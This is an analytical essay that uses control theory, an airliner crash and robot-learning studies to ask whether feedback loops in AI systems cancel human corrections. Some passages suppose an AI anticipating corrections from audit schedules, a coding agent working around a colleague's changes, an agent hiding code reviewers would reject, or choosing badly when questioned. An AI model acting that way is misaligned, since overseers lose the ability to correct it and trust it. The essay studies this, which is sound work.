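The waterbed effect also lets a designer make a loop almost completely insensitive to slow correction with only a slight increase in jitter. Bode's integral measures frequency on a linear scale, on which everything slower than one cycle a minute occupies a band about 0.1 radians per second wide. Cutting every influence in that band to a thousandth uses an area of only 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69, which amplification at other frequencies must match. Spread evenly up to 10 radians per second, that amplification averages 7%. Cutting the same influences to a millionth raises it to 15%. These figures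 follow directly from Bode's formula and seem to be the strongest reason not to rely on it for oversight.

Large amplification is also a sign that the loop is close to instability. The quantity 1/|S| is the distance between L and −1, the value at which a loop oscillates on its own. The camera's loop can tolerate about a tenth of a second of extra delay before becoming unstable at k = 10, but only about a hundredth at k = 100, where the peak of |S| is three times as high. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, found the same pattern in a controller for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft. Raising the controller's bandwidth from half its design value to one and a half times that value improved its rejection of slow disturbances, but it also raised the peak of |S| from 1.34 to 3.29 and cut the phase margin from 61 degrees to 26. They call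 the frequencies just above the bandwidth the "penalty region" and advise designers not to push the bandwidth as high as the usual stability margins allow.

An overseer who pushes hard in the penalty region may therefore break the system instead of redirecting it. The motor or control surface can reach the end of its range, where the linear theory no longer applies. Stein stressed in his lecture how dangerous this is when the process itself is unstable. He adds in the published version (Stein, 2003) that most of the dangerous applications of automatic control involve processes that diverge too fast for a person to control by hand. Stopping the controller is not a safe correction for these processes either. An X-29, for example, would be out of control in well under a second without its computer.

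A fast, brief correction is sometimes enough. Someone who wants to spoil a single photograph can jolt the camera at the right moment, and a bystander can knock a robot's arm away from a child. The weak form of the claim, that a loop cancels corrections which have no separate route, therefore holds only for corrections slow enough for the loop to keep up with.

### Loops outside the theorem

Bode's formula assumes linearity, and few AI systems are close to linear. A nonlinear loop has no single S, because the fraction of a disturbance that remains depends on the disturbance's size as well as its frequency. *Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs* (2026) therefore replaces the usual frequency plot with one that includes amplitude. An overseer who tested such a system with small pushes could not be sure how it would respond to large ones.

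However, nonlinearity does not seem to help gradual corrections get through. *A New Type of Nonlinear Disturbance Rejection* (Kuang and Lin, 2024) defines a class of nonlinear systems whose output stays within a bound set by how fast the input changes. The definition generalizes the effect of integral action in linear loops. In such a system, an input that builds up slowly enough has little effect on the output, even if the input eventually becomes large.

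Some linear loops also fall outside the theorem. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyzes a controller that uses time delays to cancel nearly repeating disturbances, such as the vibration of a rotating machine. The standard formula does not cover this controller because its L has infinitely many poles and zeros. Muramatsu proves that its integral is negative and that, with suitable settings, it amplifies nothing within its working range. The mathematical reason is similar to the one for the room with the instant heater, since L falls only in proportion to frequency. The result applies to an idealized loop in which the controller inverts a known model of the process, but it still shows that feedback does not always have to amplify something.

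A weaker limit applies to nearly every kind of controller. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, consider a loop that works in time steps. At each step, the error is the sum of the new disturbance and the loop's response. That response can depend only on earlier errors, so it cannot offset any part of the new disturbance that was unpredictable from earlier disturbances. Fang and Zhu use entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to derive a minimum size for the error. For instance, if the unpredictable part of each disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at least 2 degrees. The proof's only assumption about the controller is that it cannot react to what has not happened yet, so the limit also applies to neural networks, however well trained.

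This guarantee is real, but it covers only the part of a disturbance that the loop cannot predict. If the overseer suddenly turns the boat by 30 degrees, the camera turns with it. If the boat then stays on its new heading, the disturbance at the next step is easy to predict from the last one, and the theorem does not rule out the loop removing all of it. The parallel with a coding agent is loose, because the theorem concerns continuous quantities and an agent counts failing tests, but a colleague's unannounced change to the code similarly stands until the agent next runs the tests.

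### Corrections that the controller sees coming

So far the controller has detected a disturbance only through its effects. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) studies a controller that also receives a warning. In the paper's model, the disturbance takes time to reach the system, and in the meantime the controller receives information about it over a channel that carries at most C bits per time step. The process is linear, but the controller can be any device whose output depends only on information it has already received.

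With no warning, C is zero, and they recover a limit comparable to Bode's even for nonlinear controllers, provided that the statistics of the error settle down. With a warning, the limit loosens by exactly C. For a random disturbance that follows a bell curve,

average of log₂|S| over all frequencies ≥ (a term for unstable poles) − C

If the process is stable, the term for unstable poles is zero, and each bit per time step allows the loop to halve the disturbance at every frequency. Five bits per step would allow it to cut the disturbance to about 3%. Martins and colleagues construct a case that reaches the bound exactly. A controller that receives a complete preview of the disturbance can cancel it entirely.

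*The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation* (Zhao, Gupta and Cortes, 2015) extends the analysis to information that reaches the controller late. Advance information matters more for a system that foresees corrections, because the guarantee that some get through weakens as its predictions improve. If the camera's controller can hear the captain's orders to the helmsman, it can start turning the camera before the boat moves, and the overseer loses even the first jolt that Fang and Zhu's result guaranteed. Even if nobody deliberately warns it, a capable AI system might infer an upcoming correction from a published audit schedule, a discussion it can read, or the overseer's habits.

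For AI systems, this is an inference from a theorem about linear processes. It is also limited, because a system that anticipates a disturbance still needs enough force and speed to offset it. To the extent that the inference holds, an overseer who relied on the disturbance path would have to act quickly and unpredictably, whereas people generally want oversight to be deliberate and open.

The theorem limits how well a controller can use the warning to cancel a disturbance. A controller could instead use the warning to follow the disturbance, like the thermostat that measured the homeowner's push on the window and added it to the reference. A camera controller that receives the captain's order and changes its target by the same angle will turn the camera with the boat.

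## Can a correction that is kept up indefinitely still be cancelled?

A thermostat with a loop gain of 99 leaves 1% of a lasting push in place. An overseer who had lost the dial could therefore still reach any temperature by bringing in enough portable heaters and leaving them on. Many controllers close even this route. They keep a running total of past error and act on the total, a method that engineers call integral action, and it shrinks the lasting effect of a constant push to zero. (It supplies the "I" in PID, the type of controller that Araki and Taguchi tuned.)

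### A controller that adds up its errors

Two equations show how this works. Let y be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than its setting, u the controller's adjustment to the heating, and w an outside push. Both u and w count the degrees of warming that they would eventually cause on their own. Time runs in hours, and a prime marks a rate of change:

y′ = −y + u + w

u′ = −0.25y

Under the first equation, the room drifts toward the temperature that the adjustment and the push would together produce. Under the second, the controller keeps cutting the heating while the room is too warm, by a quarter of a degree per hour for each degree above its setting. Once the room is back at its setting, the controller holds the heating where it is instead of returning it to its usual level.

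Suppose the homeowner switches on a portable heater worth 1 degree and leaves it on, so that w = 1 from then on. The solution is y = t·e^(−t/2), where t is the time since the switch:

| Hours | Room above its setting | Controller's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 0.07 | −0.96 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | −0.9995 |

The displacement peaks at 0.74 degrees after two hours. By the twentieth hour it is below 0.001 degrees, and the controller is offsetting almost exactly the heat that the portable heater adds.

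We can find the final result without solving the equations. If the loop settles, u has stopped changing, and by the second equation that can happen only if y is zero. This is true regardless of the size of the push or how fast the room loses heat. Adding more heaters therefore doesn't change the final temperature, as long as the furnace can still cut back.

The homeowner does get exactly 4 degree-hours of extra warmth, because the controller has to build up an adjustment of −1 at a quarter of y per hour. But when the homeowner switches the heater off, the temperature follows the same curve upside down, dipping 0.74 degrees below the setting and cancelling the 4 degree-hours gained.

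Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

y″ + y′ + 0.25y = w′

The push now appears only through its rate of change, which is zero for a constant push. If the homeowner instead adds heaters steadily, so that w grows by 0.1 every hour, the room settles where 0.25y = 0.1, which is 0.4 degrees above its setting. That displacement lasts as long as the growth does, but maintaining it takes more and more heating. After 1,000 hours the heaters would warm the room by 100 degrees on their own, yet the room is still only 0.4 degrees too warm. A designer could also cancel steady growth by adding a second running total, with some loss of stability, and then only a push that kept accelerating would leave a lasting displacement.

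A push that rises and falls has a lasting effect. If w swings smoothly between +1 and −1 every 12.6 hours, the room's temperature ends up swinging between +1 and −1 in step with it. That is slightly more than it would swing with no controller, which is the kind of amplification that Bode's integral describes. The average temperature still stays at the setting.

A real furnace cannot supply less than zero heat. Suppose it normally provides 15 degrees of warming and the homeowner brings in 20 degrees' worth of heaters. The furnace shuts off completely and the room stays 5 degrees too warm, so the homeowner's correction holds because it exceeds what the furnace can offset. The running total, however, keeps growing by 1.25 an hour. If the homeowner removes the heaters after twelve hours, the furnace stays off for about another five hours while the total comes back down, and the house cools almost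 to the outdoor temperature. Engineers call this windup, and a simple controller without protection against it will overcompensate after a long, forcible correction ends.

The analysis so far covers only pushes on the room. Restoring the reference r and the sensor error n changes the second equation to u′ = 0.25(r − y − n), so the loop can settle only where y = r − n. Integral action thus raises the response to the dial from 99% to 100%, and does the same for the response to a steadily falsified sensor. The loop completely cancels a correction that an overseer keeps up forever by pushing on the room, but a correction made through the dial or the sensor takes full effect.

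### Why the controller needs an internal model

At the end of the heater example, the controller receives an error of practically zero but must keep producing an adjustment of −1, so it has to generate that constant signal by itself. An integrator (a part that accumulates its input) can do this because it holds its last value for as long as its input is zero. Control theorists call the general version of this the internal model principle. Roughly, a system that completely cancels every signal in some class must contain a part able to generate every signal in that class.

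Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own assumptions. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved the best-known one in the mid-1970s, for linear systems that divide into a controller and the "plant" it controls. Their key assumption is robustness, which requires the error to still go to zero when someone changes the plant arbitrarily but leaves the controller alone. It follows from these assumptions that the controller acts on the error and contains a model of the outside signals.

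An assumption of this kind is necessary. A controller programmed in advance to offset a 1-degree heater could subtract 1 from the heating without an integrator, but it would fail as soon as a draft reduced the heater's effect to 0.9 degrees. An even simpler case is a system whose output is zero whatever anyone does to it, which "rejects" every disturbance without modelling any of them.

Sontag's proof for linear systems takes a few lines of algebra. Let s stand for "take the rate of change", so that the heater equation becomes (s² + s + 0.25)y = s·w. In general, a linear system obeys q·y = p·w, where p and q are polynomials in s with no common factor. A class of signals also has a polynomial, π, that turns every signal in the class into zero. For constants, π is s; for steady growth, it is s²; and for oscillations at frequency ω, it is s² + ω².

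If y fades to zero for every signal in a class, and the signals themselves do not fade, then p must contain π as a factor. Otherwise some part of the signal would survive in y. Now divide q by p to get q = ap + b, where b is the remainder. Substituting this and dividing through by p gives

a·y = w − (b/p)·y

The term (b/p)·y describes a part of the system that receives only the output y and subtracts its own signal from the push. Because p contains π, that part can generate every signal in the class. In the heating example, dividing s² + s + 0.25 by s gives a = s + 1 and b = 0.25, so b/p is 0.25/s. Since 1/s means "accumulate", this is the controller, recovered from the behavior of the whole loop.

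### Sontag's condition

Sontag also proves a version for nonlinear systems that have one input and one output and respond in proportion to the input at each moment. This version requires the output to register sudden changes in the input, instead of requiring robustness and a division into plant and controller. Formally, some derivative of the output must depend directly on the current input, with a coefficient that is never zero, and no lower derivative may depend directly on it. The heated room meets this condition because its rate of warming jumps from 0 to 1 the moment the portable heater comes on.

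The proof relies mainly on the condition. If the output stays at zero, all its derivatives are zero too, including the one that depends directly on the input. Setting that derivative to zero gives an equation that determines the input at each moment from the system's internal state, so the internal state must contain a running copy of the input. Two further assumptions about the system's geometry hold automatically for linear systems, but Sontag calls them quite strong for nonlinear ones. The nonlinear theorem also requires outside signals to keep returning close to where they started, as constants and oscillations do, so it doesn't cover signals that grow steadily.

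For human correction this condition separates two kinds of insensitivity that look the same in the long run. A thermostat with a disconnected dial ignores the dial from the first second and contains no model of it. A loop with an internal model lets a new push show and then removes it. An overseer who checks the room two hours after switching on the heater will find nearly three-quarters of the intended effect and may conclude that the correction worked. (The early response is an assumption of the theorem, and a controller with advance warning might prevent it.)

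Sontag points out that the designer of a car's suspension would prefer the passengers never to notice a bump, whereas an organism often needs to detect a change before returning to normal. Sontag's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, whose receptors bind molecules from its surroundings and influence the motors it swims with. When the concentration of those molecules rises to a new constant level, receptor activity changes and then returns to its usual value.

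In the model that Sontag analyzes, some receptors are free and some have a molecule bound to them, and both kinds contribute to activity. Adding the equations for the two shows that the total concentration of receptors changes at a rate equal to the gap between actual and usual activity. The receptor total is therefore an integrator and serves as the bacterium's internal model of a constant concentration. Sontag concedes that the theorem isn't needed here, since anyone with the equations can find the integrator directly. He hopes the theorem will help biologists choose between rival models when the mechanism is unknown.

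### What this implies for correction

The effect of a standing correction that enters as a disturbance fades to zero if the correction belongs to the class of disturbances that the loop models. Many corrections amount to "keep this lower from now on", which is a constant, and integral action cancels constant disturbances. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to resist its overseer. For example, an integrator added to a heating controller to cancel the effect of drafts also cancels the effect of a portable heater that the homeowner turns on to make the room warmer.

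If a system covered by the theorems has no model of a class of signals, the theorems imply only that at least one signal in the class keeps some effect. That effect may be small, or may not be the one the overseer wanted. The steadily growing push, for example, kept an effect of 0.4 degrees, but only by growing without limit.

The files a coding agent edits seem to act as something like an integrator, because its edits stay in place and accumulate until no test fails. If a colleague makes one lasting change to a shared library to discourage some feature, without explaining why, the agent will add workarounds until the feature passes its tests again. If the colleague instead changes the library every day, the agent may always be a few repairs behind.

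"Model" is a misleading word for what an integrator contains. In the heating example, the integrator holds a single number, the current adjustment, which Sontag would call the system's "best guess" of the push. That number has no information about who is pushing, why, or what they will do if the push fails. *E. coli* likewise adapts the same way whether a scientist adds sugar to the dish or the sugar drifts in by itself.

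An internal model also doesn't give a system a motive to resist being changed. If the overseer resets the running total to zero while the heater is on, the room warms and the controller starts adding to the total again. If the overseer removes the integrator altogether, nothing in the loop opposes the removal. Under the principle, a system must contain an internal model to cancel certain signals, but an AI system would need something more to protect its own controller from alteration.

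### The abstract principle and its critics

The versions so far are about quantities such as temperature, but Wonham also developed an abstract version about systems that move from state to state by fixed rules, which looks better suited to AI. Thobani (2024) sets out its assumptions in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. It assumes that the environment's state determines the states of the controller and the plant, and that the whole system stays within a set of good states. It also assumes that the controller receives no error signal while the system is in that set, so the controller's next state depends only on its present one. Finally, it assumes that the sequence of controller states reveals the environment's starting state.

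If two environment states shared a controller state, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases, and its sequence could not be used to tell which one had occurred. Each environment state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's sequence matches the environment's.

Thobani objects that far too many things count as models on this definition. For example, when a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over rough ground, the spring's length corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground beneath the wheel, and with a suitable choice of "good states" the spring counts as a model of the terrain. Thobani argues that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behavior.

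Alfred Harwood, who studies whether effective agents must have world models, retells another of Thobani's examples in the essay *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*. High and low waves alternate on a beach every hour. The first wave either throws a radioactive rock out of reach or drags it to the seabed, where it stays. Anyone who knows the rock's position and its radioactivity, which serves as a clock, can work out whether the current wave is high or low. The rock meets the assumptions of the abstract principle, so it "models" the waves, though it controls nothing.

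Harwood accepts the proof and allows that the linear version describes useful controllers. His objection most relevant to human correction is that the abstract model is only correlational. Two accurate clocks in different towns model each other by this definition, but if someone smashes one, the other keeps running. A human correction is also an intervention. In the abstract version, the environment follows its own fixed rules, so it does not include an overseer who steps in on a whim. Harwood adds that the theorem covers only good states, although an agent also needs to know how to return from bad ones, and that it leaves out chance and the controller's actions.

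This criticism does not apply to integral action. The integrator keeps a running total of the error, so a new push changes that total, as would a sudden blow to the room's heating.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, critique the abstract version more formally. They find that its less controversial assumptions imply only that the controller models the *whole* system, including the plant and the controller itself. Getting a model of the environment alone requires also assuming that each environment state occurs together with exactly one state of everything else, which they find hard to justify. They also note that a controller facing random noise has to keep reacting even in good states, which violates the assumption that it runs on its own in those states.

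Their main result connects these models to Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs in the light of evidence. Whenever a controller has an internal model in the abstract sense, an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about something hidden, where each belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. These beliefs change over time in step with the hidden state, and no observation ever changes them. An overseer's explanation of a correction would be an observation, so it would not change them either. The result therefore does little to bring the principle closer to an AI system that forms a view of its overseer.

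Roger Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, a slogan that often appears alongside the later internal model principle. Thobani shows that their proof establishes only that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator's state is a fixed function of the system's state. That function can be constant, in which case the regulator models nothing. For example, on a green where every putt rolls into the hole, a golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator.

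### Must a capable agent model its overseer?

Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers apply more directly to AI systems, because they start from how well an agent performs and assume nothing about its design. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision from limited information and is scored by a utility function. Someone then interferes with the environment, for instance by moving objects or adding noise, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent's decisions stay close to the best possible under a large enough range of such changes, its policy (its rule for choosing actions) must encode an approximately correct causal model of the environment. The proof shows that this model can be recovered by mixing interventions in varying proportions and noting where the agent switches from one decision to another.

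The model covers only the variables that affect utility. If the overseer's behavior is among them, the theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent has learned how that behavior affects its score. For example, if a medical AI were scored on patients' health and performed well however strictly its hospital reviewed prescriptions, it would have to encode how those reviews affect patients.

But the theorem covers only interventions on the environment. Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the utility function and changes that override the agent's decision, so the theorem covers carrying the vase back but not resetting the robot's destination or stopping its arm. They also assume that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, which rules out an overseer who reacts to what the agent does. They expect the result to extend to such cases but do not prove it.

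Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that last restriction. Their agent acts repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states and can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. It succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They offer the agent either-or goals, such as "reach this outcome at most so many times, or more than that", and infer from its first action which alternative is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices yield an estimate of the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action. The error of the estimate is at most

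√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

So the agent's policy must encode a more accurate model as its goals get longer or its failures rarer. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

The bound can be too loose to show whether an agent knows about rare events. Suppose that in a certain state the overseer has a 1% chance of intervening at the next step, and that the agent handles sequences of 51 sub-goals at 90% of the best possible rate. The formula then allows an error of 2.1 percentage points, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 3.1%. The agent might know that the overseer sometimes intervenes, but the theorem does not require it to. To guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the true probability, the agent would have to handle sequences of about 22,000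 sub-goals.

Two further assumptions fit human oversight badly. The first is that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes a shutdown that the agent cannot reverse. The second is that the probabilities stay fixed, but an overseer who learns from the agent's behavior will change how they respond to it. A third assumption, that the agent observes its whole environment, may matter less, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it.

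At most, these theorems support the claim that if an agent does well over long tasks in which its overseer's interventions are common and affect its success, its policy must encode how those interventions tend to follow from its actions. This seems likely for a coding agent that works for months under reviewers who reject some of its changes. None of the theorems shows that a robust AI system must model its overseer as an overseer.

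Even then, Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or "knows" it in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous. A model of what reviewers reject would help an agent hide code they wouldn't approve of just as much as it would help the agent write code they would.

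An overseer might also use their method to find out what an agent expects the overseer to do, since the method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its internal workings. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's guarantee applies only to sufficiently competent agents, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned.

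## What happens when a person and a machine control the same variable?

An overseer who pushes a machine, watches the result, and pushes harder if it falls short acts as a second feedback controller. If the overseer and the machine have different targets for the same variable, each one's output disturbs the other. The overseer's effect depends on how strongly the machine resists and on whether the push changes the machine's target or only its position.

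### Two controllers and one door

William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, thought that conflict between control systems was the most serious malfunction a brain could have, short of physical damage. The New Savanna blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces the main passages on conflict from his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Powers defines conflict as an encounter between two control systems that try to hold the same quantity at different reference levels. Neither can reduce its own error to zero without increasing the other's, so they push in opposite directions. His example is two people who reach opposite sides of a swinging door at the same moment. Unlike two rocks that roll into each other and stop, the people keep pushing.

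Powers adds that the better the control systems are, "the more violent and disabling" the conflict becomes. The loop equations show why, although the numbers that follow are not his. Suppose that a weak spring holds a sliding door, so that each newton of force moves it by one centimeter, and let y be its distance from the middle in centimeters. A machine tries to hold the door at +1 and a person tries to hold it at −1. Each pushes with a force equal to a gain, k, times their own error:

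y = u₁ + u₂, where u₁ = k₁(1 − y) and u₂ = k₂(−1 − y)

Solving for y gives

y = (k₁ − k₂)/(1 + k₁ + k₂)

| Machine's gain | Person's gain | Door's position (cm) | Machine's force (N) | Person's force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.82 | 183 | −182 |
| 10 | 100 | −0.81 | 18 | −19 |

When the person and the machine have equal gains, the door stays midway between their target positions. Raising both gains from 10 to 100 makes each push ten times as hard, but the door stays in the same place.

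When the machine's gain is ten times the person's, the door settles close to the machine's target. The machine's loop reduces the effect of any push to 1/1,001 of what it would otherwise be, so the person's 182 newtons move the door less than two millimeters. To hold it at −1, the person would need 2,001 newtons, about the weight of 200 kilograms. If the machine's gain is 10, the person moves the door most of the way to −1 with 19 newtons.

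A high gain also turns small disagreements into large forces. With both gains at 1,000, each controller pushes with 10 newtons when their targets lie a tenth of a millimeter on either side of the middle. Powers and colleagues similarly argue that as cooperating people become more skillful at control, smaller differences between their goals or perceptions are enough to bring them into conflict. By this reasoning, a machine that holds a slightly wrong target very precisely could still end up pushing hard against its overseer.

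If both sides have integral action, each pushes harder for as long as the door is off its target. Suppose each side increases its force by 10 newtons per second for every centimeter of error. The door stays in the middle, a centimeter from each target, so after 30 seconds each side is pushing with 300 newtons. If the person can't push any harder, the machine's force rises to 301 newtons and the door settles exactly at the machine's target. The stronger side therefore wins, and gain affects only how quickly that happens. If the person now lets go, the machine is still pushing with 301 newtons, and the door slams before the machine's running total can come back down.

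Powers and colleagues describe how the nervous system might avoid such contests. A spinal reflex resists outside changes to a muscle. In their theory, the brain moves a limb by changing the reflex's reference, the simplest way to change a controlled variable "without employing violence", so it doesn't have to overpower the reflex. For the door, this would mean resetting the machine's target to −1. With a gain of 1,000, the machine would then hold the door within about a hundredth of a millimeter of the person's target, and the person could stop pushing.

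A person who pushes on a machine and feels it push back at least learns that the machine controls something the push affects, though not how to change the machine's target. To find out what an animal controls, Powers and colleagues similarly recommend disturbing a variable and watching whether the animal cancels the change. They cite a study in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker.

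### China Airlines Flight 140

On April 26, 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which put the flight system into go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft leveled off above its descent path. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode and correct the descent. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to lower the nose, but go-around mode stayed on.

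Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, both autopilots came on, for reasons that are not clear from the cockpit recording. The first officer and the autopilots were now both controlling the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose, through different parts of the tail. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged to the horizontal stabilizer, while the autopilots could also tilt the stabilizer itself. Over the next 18 seconds, as the first officer kept moving the elevators nose-down, the stabilizer went from −5.3 to −12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit.

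The system worked as its designers had intended. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission quotes a warning from an operating manual for this series of aircraft that overriding the autopilot does not cancel its trim orders. If a pilot counteracts the autopilot with the elevators, the autopilot moves the stabilizer to keep the aircraft on the scheduled path. This resembles integral action, because the stabilizer keeps moving until the pilot stops counteracting the autopilot or the stabilizer reaches its limit.

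The crew used the autopilots for about 30 seconds, and the stabilizer then stayed where the autopilots had left it. At about 510 feet the captain took over and found the elevators close to their nose-down limit. Around this time, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pitched the badly trimmed aircraft further upward. The captain gave up the landing. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, and stalled after reaching about 1,730 feet. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever.

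For about half a minute, the pilots and the autopilots were in conflict over one variable, much as Powers describes. The pilots were trying to descend, while the autopilots' target was a climb. As with the door, two large, opposing efforts produced an unremarkable result. The aircraft was descending toward the runway, and according to the commission the crew did not realize that anything was abnormal. No alarm alerted them to the stabilizer. The first officer felt strong resistance in the control wheel but kept pushing.

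The crash fits Powers's account less well. When the final climb began, the autopilots had been off for more than 20 seconds, and the captain now wanted to climb too. The danger came from the stabilizer setting, which remained after the conflict ended, just as the 301 newtons still act on the door after the person lets go.

The autopilots were also following a mode that the crew had selected by accident. The crew could have changed the mode or disconnected the autopilots, and the captain's first instruction was to disengage the mode. The commission found that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override function, and it partly blamed unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual. It listed twelve contributing factors, including the design of the lever and poor coordination between the pilots. The accident shows that a separate route for corrections is of little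 use if the people in charge can't find it within a minute, but a single accident with so many causes can't show how often such conflicts end badly.

Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the control wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Four months after the crash, the NTSB (1994), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked American regulators to require that such a push disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. The autopilot would then disconnect when a pilot pushed hard, instead of counteracting the push, though presumably an accidental push could also disconnect it.

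### A robot that learns from a push

Pushing on the A300's control wheel did not change the autopilots' target. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) developed a robot arm whose target does change when somebody pushes it. Robots that people touch usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring around its planned path. The arm gives way under a push but returns to the same path when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues object that this treats every push as a disturbance, although people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong.

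Losey and colleagues assume that the person has in mind a score for each path, which is a weighted sum of features such as the path's length and the distance between a coffee cup and the table. The robot is given the features but not the weights, θ. They also assume that people tend to push in directions that improve the score, so each push is evidence about θ. If a push were only a disturbance, it would be equally likely whatever the weights were, and the robot could learn nothing about them from it.

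Calculating the ideal response would take too long for a moving arm, so they use an approximation. The robot plans the best path for its current estimate of the weights and follows it with impedance control. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as what the person wanted. It then updates its estimate:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

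Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and the features are summed along each path. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table rises, and the arm keeps the cup low after the person lets go. In one simulation, four corrections taught the robot to avoid carrying coffee over a laptop.

The door example shows why this ends the conflict. Suppose the machine moves its target in the direction of the person's push for as long as the push lasts. (This rule is much simpler than the one Losey and colleagues use.) The person stops pushing when the door reaches −1, so the target stops moving. The machine then holds the door at −1, where the person wants it, with the same gain of 1,000 as before.

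Losey and colleagues deliberately left some resistance in the robot arm, because a person who felt none could not easily tell what the robot was planning and so would not know whether it needed another correction.

#### The study against impedance control

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with the same robot using only impedance control. The researchers could not directly measure participants' private preferences, so they chose the correct behavior and showed it to the participants beforehand.

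With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The ratings, on a seven-point scale where higher is better, mostly favored learning as well:

| Average rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
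| Robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The small difference in how easy the robot was to anticipate was not significant (p = 0.82), and neither was the difference in whether participants found its responses surprising. This may be because a robot that always returns to its old path is also easy to predict. One participant commented that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode".

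The comparison partly guarantees the gain in understanding, since a robot under impedance control cannot learn from a push. More important for disturbance rejection, every push in the study was a deliberate correction. The study therefore shows that a robot can follow physical corrections, but it did not test whether the robot can tell them apart from disturbances. A learning robot that mistook an accidental bump for a correction would change its objective and keep the change.

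#### Unintended corrections

Even a deliberate push can include unintended motion. Someone who pulls a cup down toward the table may also tilt it, and the robot may treat the tilt as intended. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a rule that updates only the weight for the feature that the push changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, the robot needed correction during 3.56 time steps on average with this rule, compared with 5.24 when it updated every weight.

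Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. When the robot had both the cup's angle and height wrong, updating one weight at a time produced a more accurate final objective. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the already correct angle but corrected the height less accurately. In both cases, it caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. It had no significant effect on how long or how hard they pushed.

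Both rules assume that the robot already has the right list of features, and the studies used only two or three. If someone pushed the arm away from a sleeping cat and "distance from the cat" was not on the list, the robot would have to attribute the push to something else. It would presumably learn the wrong thing from the push and then act on it reliably.

### Making stiffness adjustable

A machine can also give way without learning anything, as the door's machine does when its gain is only 10. For a robot's limb, gain corresponds to stiffness, the force needed to move the limb a given distance.

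*SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies stiffness in humanoid robots that learn by imitating recorded human movements. Usually in this training, a neural network controls a simulated robot and receives rewards for staying close to the recording. Any deviation reduces the reward, even when a person causes it by pushing the robot, so the network learns to resist pushes without being explicitly programmed to.

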